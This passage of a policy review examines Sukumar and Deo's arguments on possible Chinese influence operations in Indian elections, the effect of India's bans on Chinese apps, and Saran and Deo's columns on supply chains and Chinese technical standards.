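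In the most relevant incident, moderators at BIGO Live, a Chinese streaming app, were reportedly told to "reduce visibility" of protest videos during the December 2019 protests against India's citizenship law. If the report is true, a Chinese company directly interfered with Indian political speech. That doesn't establish that Beijing gave the order, since a company might also hide protests to avoid trouble with the Indian government.

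Sukumar and Deo acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun" and that there was no authoritative finding of Chinese electoral operations in India. They claim only that the conditions for such operations were in place. That is a reasonable basis for precautions, but not for their much stronger prediction that India "will encounter aggressive and bold influence operations" from China.

The gaps they found in Indian law existed regardless of China's intentions. Parliament had not yet passed a data protection law, so no independent authority could check what Chinese apps collected. The Election Commission had added a ban on fake news to its code of conduct in 2019, with little visible effect, and parties faced almost no pressure to disclose how they campaigned online. Company rules were no better. TikTok had promised to move some moderation out of China, but apparently only for its American users,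 and nobody outside the companies knew how their Indian offices received or enforced instructions.

Sukumar and Deo make three recommendations. The Election Commission's chief information security officer should bring together state election officials, intelligence agencies and the police to regularly assess foreign operations, including those in local languages. India should support the Paris Call, which commits signatories to helping prevent foreign interference in elections. Indian leaders should also raise the conduct of Chinese platforms at their informal summits with Xi Jinping.

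The chapter describes Indian political parties as major and perhaps the leading producers of disinformation in the country. Under the proposed security body, police and intelligence officers looking for Chinese propaganda would therefore spend much of their time reading domestic political speech. The chapter does not discuss this risk or include safeguards for that speech.

The app bans weakened the case further. Sukumar and Deo mention in their introduction that India had banned 224 Chinese apps in 2020, but most of the chapter treats TikTok and its rivals as if they were still operating there. A year after the first ban, the Takshashila Institution's *One Year On, Assessing the Ban on Chinese Apps* counted 267 banned apps and reported that the government had questioned ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, found their answers unsatisfactory and kept the ban. The bans closed the channel that most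 concerned Sukumar and Deo. They also removed much of the leverage behind the pair's advice on summits, which relied on Chinese companies having a large Indian business to lose. China could still use American platforms, as it had against Hong Kong and Taiwan.

### Supply chains and the columns with Saran

Deo's columns with Saran also discuss where companies make things. In April 2020 Saran called the new rule on Chinese investment "a blunt instrument", since a stake in a car maker is less likely to threaten security than one in 5G or software. Saran (2020), in *By the global ball and value chain*, discussed factories leaving China. Only three of 56 relocating companies had chosen India, but he thought new production-linked subsidies could attract more. Even a small share would matter, because Apple's hardware production in China was worth nearly $220 billion in a year when India exported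 $8.8 billion of electronics. Ray and Deo's forecast that China would retaliate against American export controls soon came true. In "From Xi with love" (January 2021), which the Macdonald-Laurier Institute in Canada reprinted, Saran and Deo describe new Chinese rules that encouraged companies incorporated in China to defy sanctions and export controls. Saran and Deo (2021), in *Communist Inc*, return to technical standards and warn that a 15-year Chinese plan, China Standards 2035, could let Beijing set the terms of trade in new industries. They also report that India's trade with China boomed in 2021 despite the border clashes and the app bans. They expect India to remain dependent on that trade and advise it to keep trading while insulating its security from the relationship. This advice is close to the "managed" interdependence of the brief and much milder than the July 2020 column, in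 which Saran wanted India to wean itself off the trade.
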